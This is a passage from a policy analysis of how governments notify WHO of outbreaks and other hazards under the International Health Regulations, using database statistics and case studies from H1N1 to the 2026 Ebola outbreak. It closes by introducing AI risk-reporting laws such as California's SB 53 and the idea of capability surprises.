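WHO's own files contain the events that reached it, whereas surveys rely on officials' accounts of what they did. WHO posts events that may concern other countries on its Event Information Site, a password-protected website for National Focal Points. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) counts 222 events from 105 states that WHO posted there between July 2007 and December 2011. Of these, 24 came from the United States, and IHR 1969 would not have required the US government to report any of them, because none involved cholera, plague or yellow fever.

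### The American events

Twelve of the 24 American postings were for human infections with a new subtype of influenza, which is on the short always-notifiable list that governments had asked for in 2004. Several involved only one patient. The other twelve events had to meet two of the four criteria, and the table gives WHO's answers for each.

| Event | Serious | Unusual | Spread | Restrictions |
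|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism from canned food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmonella* from hot peppers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmonella* from peanut products | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmonella* from products sold in the US and Canada | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contaminated heparin, a drug against blood clots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *E. coli* from raw cookie dough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
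| Typhoid from frozen fruit pulp | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome on the Mexican border | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Salmonella* from pine nuts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmonella* from salami | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lassa fever in a traveller | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nine of the twelve events met at least three criteria, so a dispute over any one criterion would not have changed the result for those nine. All twelve would still have qualified without the criterion on travel and trade restrictions. That criterion may matter more for countries whose exports other governments are quicker to ban.

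The pine nut outbreak shows how the test can catch an event that nobody considered serious. In October 2011 the United States had 42 *Salmonella* infections linked to pine nuts in six states, a small number in a country with more than a million *Salmonella* infections a year. But pine nuts had never caused a *Salmonella* outbreak, and these had come from Turkey and gone on to Canada. The government notified WHO because the event was unusual and had already crossed borders.

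In the same year the United States and Mexico jointly reported 23 suspected cases of sudden paralysis along their border. A list of named diseases could not have covered the event at the time, because doctors had not yet settled on the diagnosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. They also did not know that contaminated water had probably triggered it.

Nine of the twelve events involved a contaminated product, but in eight of those the contaminant was a bacterium or its toxin. Only the heparin and the oil spill had no connection with infection. They make up two of the 24 American postings, even though the United States has far more capacity to detect chemical hazards than most countries.

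Kohl, Thornton and colleagues (2014), in *Notifications of Public Health Events under the International Health Regulations*, later reported that the United States had submitted 59 potential emergencies to WHO since 2007. The two counts measure different things and may cover different periods. WHO does not post every event that a state notifies. For example, when the United States told it about air passengers with highly drug-resistant tuberculosis, WHO used the information to trace their contacts but did not post the cases. US government staff wrote both papers about their own work, and Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this sharing on public health is unknown.

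### WHO's event database

The Event Management System, the database in which WHO staff have logged events since 2001, is a much larger record. Not every entry is a notification, because staff also log an event if WHO asks a state to verify an unofficial report or if someone requests WHO's help. The database also covers more than six years in which IHR 1969 still applied.

WHO (2020) counts 6,360 events from 2001 to 2018. WHO confirmed (in its term, "substantiated") 4,170 of them, or 66%, meaning that the hazard was real or that there were more cases than normal. It found no abnormal number of cases in another 17% and no international risk in 7%. In 5%, it could not get enough information from the country to decide. The table gives the main causes of the confirmed events in the three regions that publish joint reports, omitting a few rare or undetermined causes.

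| Cause of confirmed events, 2001–2018 | Africa | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1,481 | 1,010 | 572 |
| Infectious disease | 1,349 (91%) | 768 (76%) | 413 (72%) |
| Unsafe food | 22 (1%) | 82 (8%) | 85 (15%) |
| Animal disease that can infect people | 26 (2%) | 74 (7%) | 29 (5%) |
| Disaster | 51 (3%) | 6 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
| Chemical | 16 (1%) | 14 (1%) | 14 (2%) |
| Faulty medicine or other medical product | 2 (<1%) | 31 (3%) | 14 (2%) |
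| Radiological or nuclear | 0 | 7 (1%) | 2 (<1%) |

Chemical and radiological events together come to 53 in 18 years, fewer than 2% of the confirmed events in these regions.

The next joint report, WHO (2022), extends the count to 7,321 events by the end of 2020, with 5,013 confirmed worldwide. Infectious disease caused 80% of these. The remaining 20% overstates the share of non-infectious events, because a quarter of it is animal diseases that can pass to people and another quarter is unsafe food, which may include some bacterial outbreaks. Excluding these two groups leaves about 10% of events, and nearly half of those are disasters.

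WHO notes that non-infectious events have become more common in the database since 2007 and attributes this to the wider scope of IHR 2005. This is plausible, but disasters account for much of the recent growth, and a government hit by an earthquake would ask WHO for help whatever Annex 2 required. In 2020, 50 of the 84 confirmed non-infectious events were disasters and two were chemical.

COVID-19 accounted for 241 of the 440 events confirmed in 2020 because some WHO regional offices opened a new entry for each country the virus reached, while others updated an existing one. The year's total therefore depends partly on how staff recorded the pandemic.

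More recent figures are similar in scale. WHO assessed 472 events in 2025 and confirmed 396, according to its report to the 2026 World Health Assembly, as summarised in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). WHO posted updates for the focal points on 88 events in 33 states. Most of these concerned avian influenza, mpox, polio and cholera, followed by the health effects of armed conflict.

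### How often governments were first

The database also records where WHO first heard of each event. If states notified promptly, their governments should usually be the first source. The table gives the share of confirmed events for which the government was the first source.

| Region | 2001–2018 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 2% | 19% |
| Americas | 56% | 66% | 74% |
| Europe | 43% | 74% | 82% |

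WHO's database lists almost no reports from African governments in 2018, largely because of how reports are recorded. Focal points in Africa report to the WHO office in their country, which passes the information to the regional office. The regional office enters it in the database, often with WHO as the source. The share recorded as coming from African governments dropped sharply in 2015, which WHO links to a change in recording rather than less reporting.

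The African confirmation rate is not comparable with those of other regions. WHO confirmed 83% of the events logged in Africa up to 2018, against 54% in the Americas and 66% in Europe, but the African office does not log all of its requests for verification, so many false alarms never enter the database.

The original reports contain some misprints in the figures behind these shares. One passage in the 2018 report lists 114 confirmed events for the Americas that year, which is the African total. The correct number is 76, and governments were the first source for 50 of them. The 2020 report gives African governments a 28% share for 2001 to 2020 and all other sources 82%, so the government share must be 18%. It also gives Europe 1,203 logged events, although its other totals imply about 1,023.

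In the Americas and Europe, governments were the first source more often in 2018 and 2020 than over the whole period. This suggests that notification improved, though the rise in the Americas was not steady and the pandemic probably inflated the figures for 2020. The latest figure for the Americas, from PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024), is 80% for July 2023 to March 2024. It covers all 118 events assessed in the region, including those PAHO did not later confirm.

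A country has not necessarily breached the rules when WHO first hears of an event from another source. A newspaper may report an outbreak during the 48 hours officials have to assess it, or the event may meet fewer than two of the Annex 2 criteria. WHO also actively searches for such reports. In the same eight and a half months, PAHO's systems screened about 1.64 million articles, and its staff picked out 1,590 possible signals and asked governments to verify 22 of them.

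Governments often miss the 24-hour limit for answering these requests. In 2018, focal points in the Americas sent WHO enough information to assess the risk within a day for 39% of requests, and took more than two days for 53%. European focal points met the deadline for 67%. In 2020, when many of the requests concerned COVID-19, focal points met the deadline for 62% in the Americas and 88% in Europe. In 2025, states worldwide answered 61% of WHO's 255 requests within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan objects that WHO's report does not explain what happened to the other hundred or so.

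### Formal notifications in the Western Pacific

The global database mixes notifications with rumours and requests for help. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) separated them for the Western Pacific by reviewing the emails of WHO's regional office. The review found 34,438 emails from September 2006 to January 2017, but only 89 notifications under Article 6. The region has 27 states, so this is about one notification per state every three years.

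New influenza viruses accounted for 43 of the 89 notifications, including 32 reports of the 2009 pandemic strain. Another 11 concerned Zika virus or its complications. The notifications covered 33 diseases and one nuclear accident after an earthquake. Every state except Tuvalu notified at least one event. Li and Li, who both worked at the regional office, conclude that the system functions. However, some states may have notified only their first case of pandemic influenza, since without those 32 reports the rate falls to about one notification per state every five years.

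Such totals depend heavily on the counting rule. An earlier WHO review of the same mailbox found 24 separate notifications of H5N1 avian influenza from four countries and areas between January 2010 and mid-2013, and more than 30 of H7N9, another avian strain. Li and Li count four H5N1 events and two H7N9 events for the whole decade, because they treat a country's first case as the event and later cases as updates. Both methods are valid, but a comparison between regions means little unless it uses the same method for both.

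States set up focal points to fulfil their duty to notify WHO, but the focal points sent few formal notifications and used the network more to talk to each other. Li and Li found 273 events on which focal points had exchanged information directly, for instance to trace the contacts of a traveller with tuberculosis or measles. The true number is higher, since focal points did not always copy WHO in.

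The low count in the Western Pacific is not unusual, since WHO's 2010 study of its own databases also found few notifications.

### Whether notification covers all hazards

States have used Annex 2 for far more than the three diseases on the old list. In the Americas in 2023 and 2024, the infections that PAHO confirmed most often were dengue, measles and Oropouche virus, none of which IHR 1969 covered. States have also reported illnesses before identifying them. Cambodia notified WHO of an unknown disease that was killing children and turned out to be a severe form of hand, foot and mouth disease.

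The record is thinner and uneven for hazards other than infection. Nine of the 59 events that PAHO confirmed in that period were not infectious, and of these, six involved faulty products and only one was chemical. In the Western Pacific, the few non-infectious events between 2010 and 2013 included a problem with seaweed products in Australia and the nuclear accident in Japan.

The small number of chemical and radiological notifications alone does not prove that states are failing to report. Most chemical leaks harm only people nearby and would not meet two of the Annex 2 criteria, whereas infected people can carry a disease elsewhere. Even if every state complied fully, WHO might still receive notifications of fifty outbreaks for each chemical accident. To tell whether states report too few chemical and radiological events, researchers would need to know how many met the criteria, and the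 joint reports do not include that figure.

Unsafe food made up 15% of confirmed events in Europe up to 2018 but 1% in Africa, and food in Africa is unlikely to be that much safer. WHO attributes the high European share partly to established networks that pass such events on, such as the European Union's rapid alert system for food and animal feed. Where no comparable network exists, a health ministry may never hear of a contaminated shipment. The same is probably true of chemical and radiological events, since most focal points in the 2010 survey had no access to information about them.

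The all-hazards duty has worked best for unlisted infections and for contaminated goods. States do report chemical and nuclear accidents under it, but too rarely for the records to show that they do so routinely. The broad wording allowed these reports, but a focal point also needs laboratories and contacts between agencies to make them.

### Decisions that leave no trace

When an official works through the flowchart and reaches "Not notified at this stage", the IHR do not oblige the state to tell WHO about the assessment. WHO's databases then have no entry for the event unless WHO learns of it in some other way. Nobody can therefore say how many events states assess each year, or what share of them they notify.

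This gap also prevents anyone from calculating the instrument's sensitivity from the records. If a ministry dismissed an important event and no journalist or foreign government noticed it, the event is missing from the data.

The share of events that WHO confirms, 66%, does not measure the instrument's positive predictive value. It includes events that WHO learned of from the press, to which no official may have applied Annex 2. WHO's standard for confirming an event is also looser than the one Edelstein and colleagues used for importance, since an outbreak can be real and larger than normal without mattering to any other country.

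A few decisions not to notify are known because WHO asked about them. In 2008 PAHO requested an assessment of a measles outbreak in the United States, which it saw as a possible threat to the campaign to eliminate the disease. The US government, which had already published information about the outbreak, replied that the event did not meet the criteria for notification. Without the request, PAHO would have known about the outbreak but not why the government decided not to notify.

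States can also consult WHO about doubtful events under Article 8, but few do. Li and Li found only 14 such consultations in the Western Pacific in ten years, all from five countries. Doubtful events are surely at least as common as clear ones, so officials must have decided most of them without consulting WHO. The firmer wording of Article 8 since 2025 may lead to more consultations.

When a country reports no events, it is hard to know why. Between July 2023 and March 2024, PAHO logged 14 events in Honduras and none in neighbouring El Salvador or Nicaragua. Honduras may have had more outbreaks, looked harder for them or been more willing to report them. In its review of the Western Pacific, WHO suggests that states that report nothing may have had no qualifying event or may lack the capacity to detect one. Political pressure, which focal points have described, may also keep states from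 reporting. The record is clearer for Venezuela, because PAHO asked it to verify three events in the same period and recorded no response to any of them.

A national log of every event that officials assessed, with the date and their answers to the four questions, would fill much of the gap. Researchers could check it a year later for events that the ministry had dismissed but that went on to spread. The log would not cover events that officials never assessed. It would also give other governments written evidence of who knew about an outbreak and when, which would especially discourage states with a lot to hide from keeping one.

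## How the instrument fared in real emergencies

Without such logs, the only way to see how Annex 2 worked in a particular emergency is to reconstruct what officials knew and when. Governments seldom say how they answered the four questions, but the facts known at the time are usually enough to answer at least two of them.

### Influenza in 2009

On 15 April 2009, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified an H1N1 influenza virus of pig origin in a ten-year-old boy in California. Two days later, it identified the virus in a nine-year-old girl who had never met him. The United States notified WHO on 18 April. Both children had recovered from a mild illness, so an official applying the four criteria might well have judged that the event was not serious. But new influenza subtypes are always notifiable, so officials did not have to make that judgment.

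Even this short list needed some interpretation. Annex 2 refers to influenza "caused by a new subtype", but the virus was nominally an H1N1, like a seasonal influenza that had circulated for decades. It still qualified because WHO's case definition covers viruses whose surface protein does not descend from strains already common among people, and this virus's protein came from pigs.

Mexico had a much larger outbreak and no diagnosis. In March and early April, hundreds of people in La Gloria, a village in the state of Veracruz, developed fevers and coughs. PAHO noticed press reports and asked the government about them, and Mexico confirmed an outbreak of respiratory illness on 12 April. Laboratory tests did not confirm the new virus until 23 April. Until then, officials using the flowchart could assess the illness only as an event of unknown cause, and they could easily dismiss coughs at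 the end of the influenza season as neither serious nor unusual. Whether the virus was clearly notifiable therefore depended on a country's ability to identify it.

An Emergency Committee, the group of outside experts who advise the Director-General on whether an event is a PHEIC, met for the first time on 25 April. Hardiman notes that it convened by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it. The Director-General declared the first PHEIC the same day, a week after the American notification. Several countries then imposed travel and trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, and dropped or changed some of these after WHO contacted them. Governments that reported promptly still suffered for it, much as Peru and India had.

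### Contaminated milk and a damaged reactor

In 2008 Chinese dairies sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. It caused kidney stones and kidney failure; about 294,000 children fell ill and six died. Anema and colleagues list the contaminated exports among the events that officials have considered potential PHEICs, along with Japan's 2011 nuclear accident.

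The melamine event involved no microbe or named disease, so it could enter the flowchart only through the middle box. Kidney stones are rare in babies, and a cluster of them is both serious and unusual. Once it emerged that two of the companies involved had exported formula to five countries in Asia and Africa, the event also met the other two criteria. An official who had these facts and used the instrument would almost certainly have concluded that the event was notifiable.

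The facts did not reach such an official in time. Sanlu, the largest of the companies, had received complaints since December 2007. It told the city government of Shijiazhuang about the contamination on 2 August 2008, six days before the Olympic Games opened in Beijing, but the city did not inform the province until September. Sanlu's part-owner, the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra, had also learned of the problem in August. New Zealand's government told the Chinese government directly on 8 September, and the public recall followed three days later. It is unclear who first told WHO, but the delay that mattered was the five weeks already lost inside China. The three-day limit does not cover the time a city takes to inform higher levels of government, and WHO cannot know when a city is withholding information.

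The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station could not have stayed secret. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the station's power on 11 March 2011, and television stations broadcast the first explosion the next day. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. The event was clearly serious and unusual, and a week later, when Japan found radioactive iodine in milk and spinach, other countries began restricting Japanese food. Li and Li's review of the regional office's emails confirms that Japan notified WHO. But the accident was already public, and a separate 1986 treaty already provided for reporting such accidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Director-General never declared a PHEIC.

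Fukushima shows that a state will use the all-hazards duty to report a nuclear accident, but it is little evidence of whether the duty brings hidden accidents to light. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so outside the area where it began, the release may not have met the two criteria required for notification. Only the state where it happened could have assessed whether it met them within that area.

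### Birth defects without a known cause

In early 2015 thousands of people in north-eastern Brazil developed a rash. Brazil told WHO on 2 March, before anyone had identified the illness. Some patients had dengue, but tests for several other infections were negative, and no laboratory had yet tested for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus considered harmless. Although the illness was mild and had killed nobody, an official could have answered yes to two of the instrument's questions, because the number of cases was large and the cause was unknown. Brazil's national laboratory confirmed Zika in May.

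The more important report came on 30 October, when Brazil told WHO of 54 babies born with microcephaly, an abnormally small head. Microcephaly has many causes and was on no list of diseases that threaten other countries. But the cluster was serious and unusual, so it met two of the four criteria, which was enough to require notification. Nobody could yet judge the risk of international spread, because it depended on the cause, which was still unknown. If Annex 2 had required a risk of international spread, Brazil could have argued that it had no duty to notify until scientists had explained the defects.

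WHO also acted before it knew the cause. On 1 February 2016 the Director-General declared a PHEIC over the clusters of microcephaly and other neurological disorders, not over Zika infection itself. By then Brazil had more than 4,000 suspected cases, many of which doctors later ruled out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded in April that Zika caused the defects.

The open-ended test worked about as well as it could here, and the government was willing to report. But officials can notify an effect only after it appears. The mothers had caught Zika months before they gave birth, so the virus had already spread through much of Latin America when the cluster of births appeared. French Polynesia had a Zika epidemic in 2013 and 2014 but recognised an increase in malformations only in November 2015, when its health authorities reviewed their records after the news from Brazil.

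### Pneumonia in Wuhan

The cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan in December 2019 was almost exactly the event the negotiators had in mind after SARS, an unknown respiratory illness in a large Chinese city with an international airport. The earliest known patients fell ill in the first half of the month. On 27 December a hospital doctor, Zhang Jixian, reported several patients with unexplained pneumonia to local health officials. Around the same time, a private laboratory told another Wuhan hospital that a patient's sample contained a new coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS.

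On 30 December a different laboratory wrongly reported that a patient had SARS. A confirmed case of SARS would have required notification without applying the four criteria. The actual virus was a close relative of the SARS virus that appeared on neither of the Annex 2 lists, so notification depended on the middle box and the four criteria.

| Date | What was known | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A few patients with pneumonia of unknown cause; one laboratory finding of a SARS-like virus | Unusual; a case for restrictions, given what happened in 2003 |
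| 31 December | 27 patients, seven of them severely ill, many linked to one seafood market; enquiries from abroad | Serious, unusual, restrictions |
| 3 January | 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill | The same three |
| 13 January | A confirmed case in Thailand | All four |

By 31 December it would have been very hard to work through the flowchart honestly and reach "Not notified at this stage". A cautious official could have argued for waiting because nobody had died, 27 patients are few in a city of 11 million people in winter, and the city's health commission said it had found no clear evidence that the illness passed between people. But these points bear only on seriousness and spread. The other two criteria still favoured notification, because the agent was unknown and a similar disease, SARS, had led to restrictions.

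WHO's office in China learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, not from a notification. The same day, WHO's media-monitoring system picked up a report from ProMED, an outbreak alert service, and health officials in Taiwan emailed WHO to ask about the cases. On 1 January WHO asked the Chinese authorities to verify the reports, and it repeated the request the next day. Chinese officials sent information on 3 January.

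The IHR allow 24 hours for a first reply to such a request, and China took about two days. Annex 1 does not specify when the time limits for assessment and notification start, so it is unclear whether China also missed the deadline for notification. The limits are 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification. If they ran from 31 December, when China's National Health Commission sent a team to Wuhan, the deadline was 3 January, the day the information arrived. If they ran from Zhang's report on 27 December, the deadline was 30 December. A government could therefore argue that it had kept to the rules in a case that many people regard as their most conspicuous failure.

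The evidence of reluctance is stronger at local level. On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to report cases of unexplained pneumonia and forbade anyone to release information without permission. Police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues in a private chat group. The statement that WHO found online appeared only after the commission's internal orders had leaked.

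Two official reviews of the episode placed the blame somewhat differently. The Independent Panel (2021), which WHO's Director-General set up at the Assembly's request, concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and that the IHR hindered rapid action more than they helped it. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without waiting for a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The expert committee that reviewed the IHR's functioning, led by the German epidemiologist Lothar Wieler, thought most of the rules were sound and put more weight on states' failure to carry them out.

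On notification specifically, the dates support Wieler's committee, because the existing criteria already covered the event. The dates also suggest that prompt notification by China would, on its own, have gained WHO a few days at most, since WHO knew of the cluster by 31 December. That delay is much shorter than the 87 days for SARS, though the internet probably contributed as much to the improvement as the IHR did.

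The longer delays came after the first message to WHO, so the duty to keep WHO informed after notifying mattered more in Wuhan than that message did. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, but the first public sequence appeared on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people.

WHO then caused a further delay. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, could not agree, and met again a week later, when the Director-General declared a PHEIC. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Independent Panel's view that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the first meeting. Annex 2 did not cause this delay, because it governs what states report, not what WHO does with the reports.

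### A cruise ship and a mining district in 2026

WHO received reports of two outbreaks within four days of each other in May 2026. On 2 May, the United Kingdom's focal point notified WHO of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the South Atlantic (WHO, 2026). Two people had died and one was critically ill. The same day, a South African laboratory identified hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. By 8 May there were six confirmed cases, all of the Andes virus, a hantavirus that occasionally passes between people in close contact (WHO, 2026).

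WHO does not say which route through Annex 2 the British officials used. Their description closely matches the wording on respiratory clusters in the middle box since September 2025. The event was serious and unusual, and it had already crossed borders. There were 147 people of 23 nationalities on board, and patients were in hospital on another continent.

The notification came three weeks after the first death. A passenger died on board on 11 April, and nobody tested him for any microbe. His close contact went ashore on Saint Helena on 24 April and died in Johannesburg two days later. A third passenger fell ill with signs of pneumonia and left Ascension Island for a South African hospital on 27 April. A single untested death at sea would probably not have met the two criteria needed for notification. Two deaths and a case of severe pneumonia among people on the same ship would have met them,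 so the avoidable part of the delay was closer to five days than to three weeks.

The duty to notify is also hard to apply to a ship, because it depends on the territory where an event occurs. The vessel flew the Dutch flag, two of the passengers had come ashore in British territories, and the laboratory was in South Africa. The United Kingdom notified WHO and the others cooperated, but the rules did not make it obvious who should notify first, and each government could have left it to another.

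The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) went much worse. WHO (2026) reports that on 5 May it received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO does not name the source of the alert. Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on 15 May. The same day, the DRC government declared an outbreak and Uganda confirmed a case imported from the DRC.

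The early laboratory results had been false negatives. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the laboratory in the nearby city of Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April and found no Ebola, because its GeneXpert machine could not detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species responsible. More tests came back negative before specialists in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, found the virus.

Ebola is on the always-assessed list, so a correct result would have obliged officials to apply the four criteria. The false negative removed that prompt, but an unknown illness that was killing health workers already met two of the criteria because it was serious and unusual. If anything, a negative Ebola test should have made the deaths seem more unusual. The facts in the 5 May alert gave the DRC grounds to notify at once, ten days before it knew what the disease was.

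The exact date of the notification is unclear. On 16 May WHO was still following up with the focal points of both countries "on the official IHR notification", which may mean that the formal notice had not arrived or merely that WHO wanted more detail. Think Global Health (2026) reports that WHO itself waited for the confirmatory tests before announcing anything publicly. Officials seem to have thought they should wait for a laboratory result before speaking, which even IHR 1969 did not require.

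There is little sign that either government wanted to hide the outbreak. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO thanks both for their "frankness", a diplomatic compliment that it did not have to offer. The Director-General declared a PHEIC within two days of laboratory confirmation, and was the first Director-General to declare one before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026).

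The longest delay by far came before the alert. WHO at first described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are less than three weeks apart. Genetic sequencing later showed that both figures were too low, dating the start of the outbreak to February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that doctors had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. No wording in Annex 2 could have helped while doctors mistook the cases for malaria or typhoid. By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

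Reporting became simpler once everybody knew what to look for. On 22 May the Emergency Committee recommended that the DRC and Uganda notify suspected, probable and confirmed cases every day (WHO, 2026). When a doctor returned to France infected, the French authorities already had a name and a diagnostic test for the disease, and they notified the confirmed case on 24 June (WHO, 2026). In effect, countries used Annex 2's open-ended criteria for the first alert and a fixed rule for a named disease afterwards.

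### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance is the process by which microbes become able to survive the drugs used against them. Unlike the emergencies discussed so far, it usually has no beginning that anyone can date, even in retrospect. It directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019, far more than most of the outbreaks that states do notify.

Suppose the share of bloodstream infections that resist a hospital's standard antibiotic rises by two percentage points a year, from 10% to 40% over 15 years. This would be a disaster for patients, but officials would see nothing unexpected in any single year, because each figure would be about what they would predict from the previous ones. Officials use Annex 2 to assess events, and a slow rise never produces an event that stands out from what is normal.

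There is still a good argument that some antibiotic resistance is notifiable. Annex 2 includes new or emerging resistance among its examples of treatment failure, which counts towards seriousness, so the drafters evidently did not mean to exclude it. Resistant bacteria travel in patients, food and animals, so they can readily meet the criterion on international spread. The trend also includes distinct events, such as the first infection that no available drug can cure or the discovery of a new resistance gene. In November 2015 researchers in China described *mcr-1*, a gene that protects bacteria against colistin, an antibiotic of last resort, and passes easily from one bacterium to another. Early notice of such a gene, like early notice of a new virus, lets other countries test for it.

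The reply is that notification suits problems that a rapid response can contain, and resistance is rarely one of them. When laboratories elsewhere searched their stored samples for *mcr-1*, they soon found it in dozens of countries, including in samples several years old, so WHO could not have stopped it at a border. The remedies are better prescribing, cleaner hospitals and new drugs, which take years and don't depend on notification within 24 hours. If every country notified every worrying laboratory result, the focal points and WHO would have many more reports to sift through, and countries with good laboratories would look the most dangerous. Other governments might then avoid those countries' hospitals or meat.

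The reply is persuasive about the trend but weaker about the first appearance of something new. It also assumes that early notice would come too late, which is partly because no one is looking early enough. A gene now present in dozens of countries was once present in only one. Officials in Haustein and colleagues' survey disagreed over the same difficulty in the case of resistant *Klebsiella*.

One remedy would be to set a threshold in advance, such as a share of infections resistant to a last-resort drug, and treat crossing it as the event. This would catch slow trends that the four questions miss, but like the case-number thresholds that many focal points wanted, it would work only for dangers that experts already expect. A separate system of regular reporting, in which countries send the same figures every year whether or not anything has happened, fits the problem better. WHO has run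 one since 2015.

### Where the delays arose

According to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the protocol for a study of reporting delays, timely reporting depends on a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell other countries. The wording of the criteria is a third possible source of failure. The emergencies can be grouped fairly clearly by these three sources of failure.

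| Event | Route into the flowchart | Criteria met early on | How WHO first heard | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 in the United States, 2009 | Always notifiable | None needed | US government | Little delay |
| H1N1 in Mexico, 2009 | Any other event | Open to dispute before laboratory results | Press reports | Detection |
| Melamine, 2008 | Any other event | Serious, unusual | Unclear | Willingness, at local level |
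| Fukushima, 2011 | Any other event | Serious, unusual | Accident already public | Little delay |
| Microcephaly in Brazil, 2015 | Any other event | Serious, unusual | Brazilian government | Detection: harm appeared months after infection |
| Wuhan, 2019 | Any other event | Serious, unusual, restrictions | Local authority's public statement | Willingness, at local level; slow follow-up |
| Hantavirus, 2026 | Probably any other event | Serious, unusual, spread | UK government | Detection |
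| Ebola in the DRC, 2026 | Any other event until diagnosis | Serious, unusual | Alert from an unnamed source | Detection |

In six of the eight rows, the event was both serious and unusual on the early facts, which was enough to require notification. The criteria on spread and restrictions, over which officials disagreed most in the survey, hardly affected the outcome. Mexico's outbreak of respiratory illness is the only one of the eight in which the wording of the criteria left real doubt. The criteria fail more fundamentally on antimicrobial resistance, because it is a trend rather than an event, and better laboratories and franker governments would not change that.

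Late detection was most often the main cause of delay, and the most recent case is the clearest example. Annex 2 does not require a diagnosis, but nobody can apply it until someone notices that several deaths are connected. In the DRC this took months, and even on the ship it took two weeks.

Unwillingness to report was decisive less often, and where it was, it began below the national government. Officials in Shijiazhuang and Wuhan had their own reasons to stay silent, and a duty that binds states did little to change that. The information got out through a foreign government in one case and a leaked document in the other. This suggests that the provision letting WHO act on unofficial reports is at least as valuable as the duty to notify.

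Inability to detect an outbreak can be hard to distinguish from unwillingness to find or report one. A ministry that prefers not to know can leave its laboratories without money, and the result will look like a failure of detection. Officials who wait for a test result may be careful, or they may welcome an excuse to delay. The dates of the Ebola outbreak fit either explanation, although WHO's praise and the speed of events after 15 May favour the view that officials were being careful.

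### What famous cases leave out

People remember these emergencies because they turned out badly or came close to it, so a test of whether an event is serious and unusual will naturally give the right answer for them. Famous emergencies can show where the instrument would have missed a disaster, but not where it would have raised a false alarm, so they would not have suggested the low specificity that Edelstein and colleagues found.

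Looking only at well-known emergencies can make failure seem either more or less common than it is. They leave out successes, because if a country notifies WHO of three odd cases of pneumonia and contains them, no commission investigates and few people hear of it. They also leave out successful concealment, since we know about the cases in which local officials kept quiet only because they did not manage it for long.

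Knowing what followed in Wuhan makes the laboratory report of 27 December stand out from everything else that Chinese health officials received that week, but it was harder to pick out at the time. A fair assessment would compare the Wuhan cluster with the other pneumonia clusters from that winter that did not become emergencies. There is no public record of how many there were.

These emergencies are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the thousands of events in WHO's database. A random sample of those events, with the dates on which each ministry first heard of the event, assessed it and wrote to WHO, would give a much better estimate of how often the criteria fail, at least for reported events.

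## What current AI rules require to be reported

Rules on reporting dangers from AI are much newer than the IHR. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, duties for developers of the most advanced AI have applied since August 2025.

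### Frontier models and capability surprises

An AI model is a program that gains its abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well on large amounts of text or other data. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

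Developers use capability evaluations to learn what a model can do. They set it tasks, such as finding a security flaw in software, and score the results. An evaluation can reveal only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Users may also get more out of the same model later by giving it better instructions or connecting it to other software. A capability surprise occurs when an AI system proves able to do something that its developer or the authorities had not expected at that time.

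Two hypothetical examples of unexpected abilities help in reading the rules. In the first, a developer discovers two months after releasing a model that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. In the second, another developer discovers that its model can identify the author of an anonymous text from a few paragraphs, which could expose whistleblowers and dissidents in any country. Neither ability has harmed anyone yet.

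### The American laws

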